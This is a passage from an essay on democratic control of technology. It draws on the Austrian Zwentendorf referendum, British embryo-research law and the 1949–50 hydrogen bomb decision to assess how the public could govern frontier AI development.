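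Bayer, in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, thinks party politics decided the vote, which many Austrians remember as a victory for a popular movement. The People's Party told its supporters to follow their consciences, and many of those who favoured nuclear power stayed at home. Days before the vote, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. Opinion later moved back towards opening the plant, and the question stayed open until the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

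Bayer's account weakens the claim that Austrians had made a considered judgement about nuclear power. It doesn't make the decision less democratic, since voters in every election have mixed motives. The larger failing was the timing. If the government had asked voters before construction began, they could have said no without wasting the cost of a power station.

### How Britain permitted embryo research

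The birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, in England in 1978, raised the question of what scientists should be allowed to do with embryos. In 1982 the government asked a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to advise it. Its members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and a social worker, but only one researcher who worked on embryos. In 1984 the committee recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under licence from a new public authority, and making any later research a crime. Three members opposed all research on embryos.

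In February 1985 British MPs voted 238–66 for a bill to ban embryo research, but its opponents used up the time available and the bill lapsed. Scientists and patients' groups then spent five years lobbying. In April 1990, days after doctors announced pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid inherited disease, MPs voted 364–193 to permit research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began licensing it the following year.

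The authority later handled a harder case, mitochondrial donation. Some women carry faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and can pass on fatal diseases. Doctors can avoid this by using a donor's egg, so the child inherits a small amount of DNA from a third person. From 2011 the authority commissioned several scientific reviews and consulted the public through workshops, open meetings, a representative survey and an online questionnaire. The Commons approved the technique in February 2015 by 382 to 128, and the Lords by 280 to 48. Ten years later doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births.

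The sociologist Michael Mulkay found that, in the 1980s debate, the research lobby's campaign did a great deal to change MPs' minds. Mitochondrial donation led to a similar dispute, because most people who filled in the online questionnaire opposed it, while participants in the survey and workshops were more favourable. The authority gave more weight to the survey and workshops, which didn't depend on who chose to respond. That was reasonable, although it also produced the answer researchers wanted. In both cases, however, elected members had the final vote and could have refused.

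The 14-day limit also had little effect on research for the first quarter of a century after Parliament adopted it. Nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for 14 days until about 2016, so the rule stopped hardly any experiments that scientists were able to do.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials responded by calling for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer.

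None of the eight General Advisory Committee members present supported the crash programme. The committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but warned that the weapon "might become a weapon of genocide". Six members wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

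The five commissioners split 3–2 against the bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes how the bomb's supporters then lobbied the military, Congress and the White House. After a senator mentioned the weapon on television, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing it in public. He decided on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. An aide to the secretary of state recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told that they could, and said there was no choice.

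Truman announced the decision that day. But in a letter (Truman, 1950, *President's Secretary's Files*), he left the scale and pace of the work to the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department, and ordered officials to publish nothing more without his approval.

Several of the scientists believed they had lost the argument because of secrecy. A poll taken around the time of the announcement casts doubt on this, since 73% supported building the bomb and 18% opposed it. But about half of the respondents would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. Galison and Bernstein consider Truman's decision "virtually inevitable", given his own views and pressure from Congress.

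Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded instead in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisory committee was basically right. He calculated that the United States could have waited for a Soviet hydrogen bomb test and still caught up in time, protected meanwhile by its much larger stock of atomic bombs. In *The New York Review of Books*, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, accepted York's technical argument but thought any president who held back alone would have suffered very heavy political damage if the Soviet Union had then seemed to pull ahead. He believed the real mistake was that nobody offered Truman a third option, a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which was close to what Fermi and Rabi had proposed.

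Bundy's criticism is the most useful for AI. An open debate in 1949 might well have ended with the public choosing the hydrogen bomb. But it would have given more people a chance to develop the Fermi–Rabi proposal, which the government's own staff never studied.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Five conditions made public control easier in these cases, though only Zwentendorf had all of them in full:

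| Case | Public money | Fixed site | Few developers | Time to decide | Feared rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing in Cambridge | Mostly | Yes | Two universities | About half a year | Only other universities |
| Supersonic airliner | Mostly | Yes | One main builder | Eight years | Concorde and the Tu-144 |
| Zwentendorf | Yes, through public utilities | Yes | One | Years | None |
| British embryo research | Partly | Licensed laboratories | Few | Six years from report to law | None |
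| Hydrogen bomb | Yes | Yes | One government | Four months | The Soviet Union |
| Frontier AI | Little | Data centres, but companies can choose where | A handful, including Chinese companies | Months between models | China |

The hydrogen bomb meets the first three conditions as well as any case in the table. Those conditions gave Truman complete control over the project, while the public had none. Money, sites and a small number of developers help determine whether a government can stop a technology, but whether it will let the public take part depends more on how much time it thinks it has and how much it fears a rival.

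A project that depends on public money needs Congress's approval to continue. Congress stopped the airliner by declining to pay for it. Both houses must approve spending, so 51 senators could end the project even after the House had changed its mind. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so the companies can carry on unless Congress passes a law to stop them. Both houses would have to pass that law, and the president could veto it.

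Frontier AI depends on data centers, but a company that one town refuses can train its models elsewhere and still sell them in that town. Cambridge had more influence because biotechnology companies wanted to be near two universities there. The city also had legal powers over public health, which the proposed global assembly on AI would lack.

AI comes closest to meeting the condition of having few developers. A law that covered five American companies would reach nearly all of the country's frontier development. But once a company has published a model's weights, officials can't recall every copy, whereas Austria could keep one power station closed.

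The public has little time to make decisions about frontier AI, but Cambridge and Britain found two ways to handle short deadlines. The Cambridge council stopped the riskiest work while its panel met, so the researchers couldn't settle the question by going ahead. Five months would be a long pause in frontier AI, where OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart. It would also be longer than the best American models' lead of roughly three months over the best Chinese open model. Britain's approach would be to set a limit before anyone reaches it. A ban on fully automated AI research might cost companies fairly little today, but it would cost them more and be harder to pass as they automated more of the work.

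Competition from Concorde did not save the American supersonic airliner, but Concorde threatened only sales and prestige, and the government's own reviewers had concluded that the threat was small. American officials fear that China could gain a military advantage from AI as well as a commercial one, which makes the situation much more like 1949. This time no secrecy order restricts the debate, so voters and legislators can at least consider an agreement before a president decides there is no choice.

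Such an agreement would be harder to verify than the one Fermi and Rabi proposed. American aircraft had detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust far outside Soviet territory. Satellite photographs can show a Chinese data centre, but not whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.
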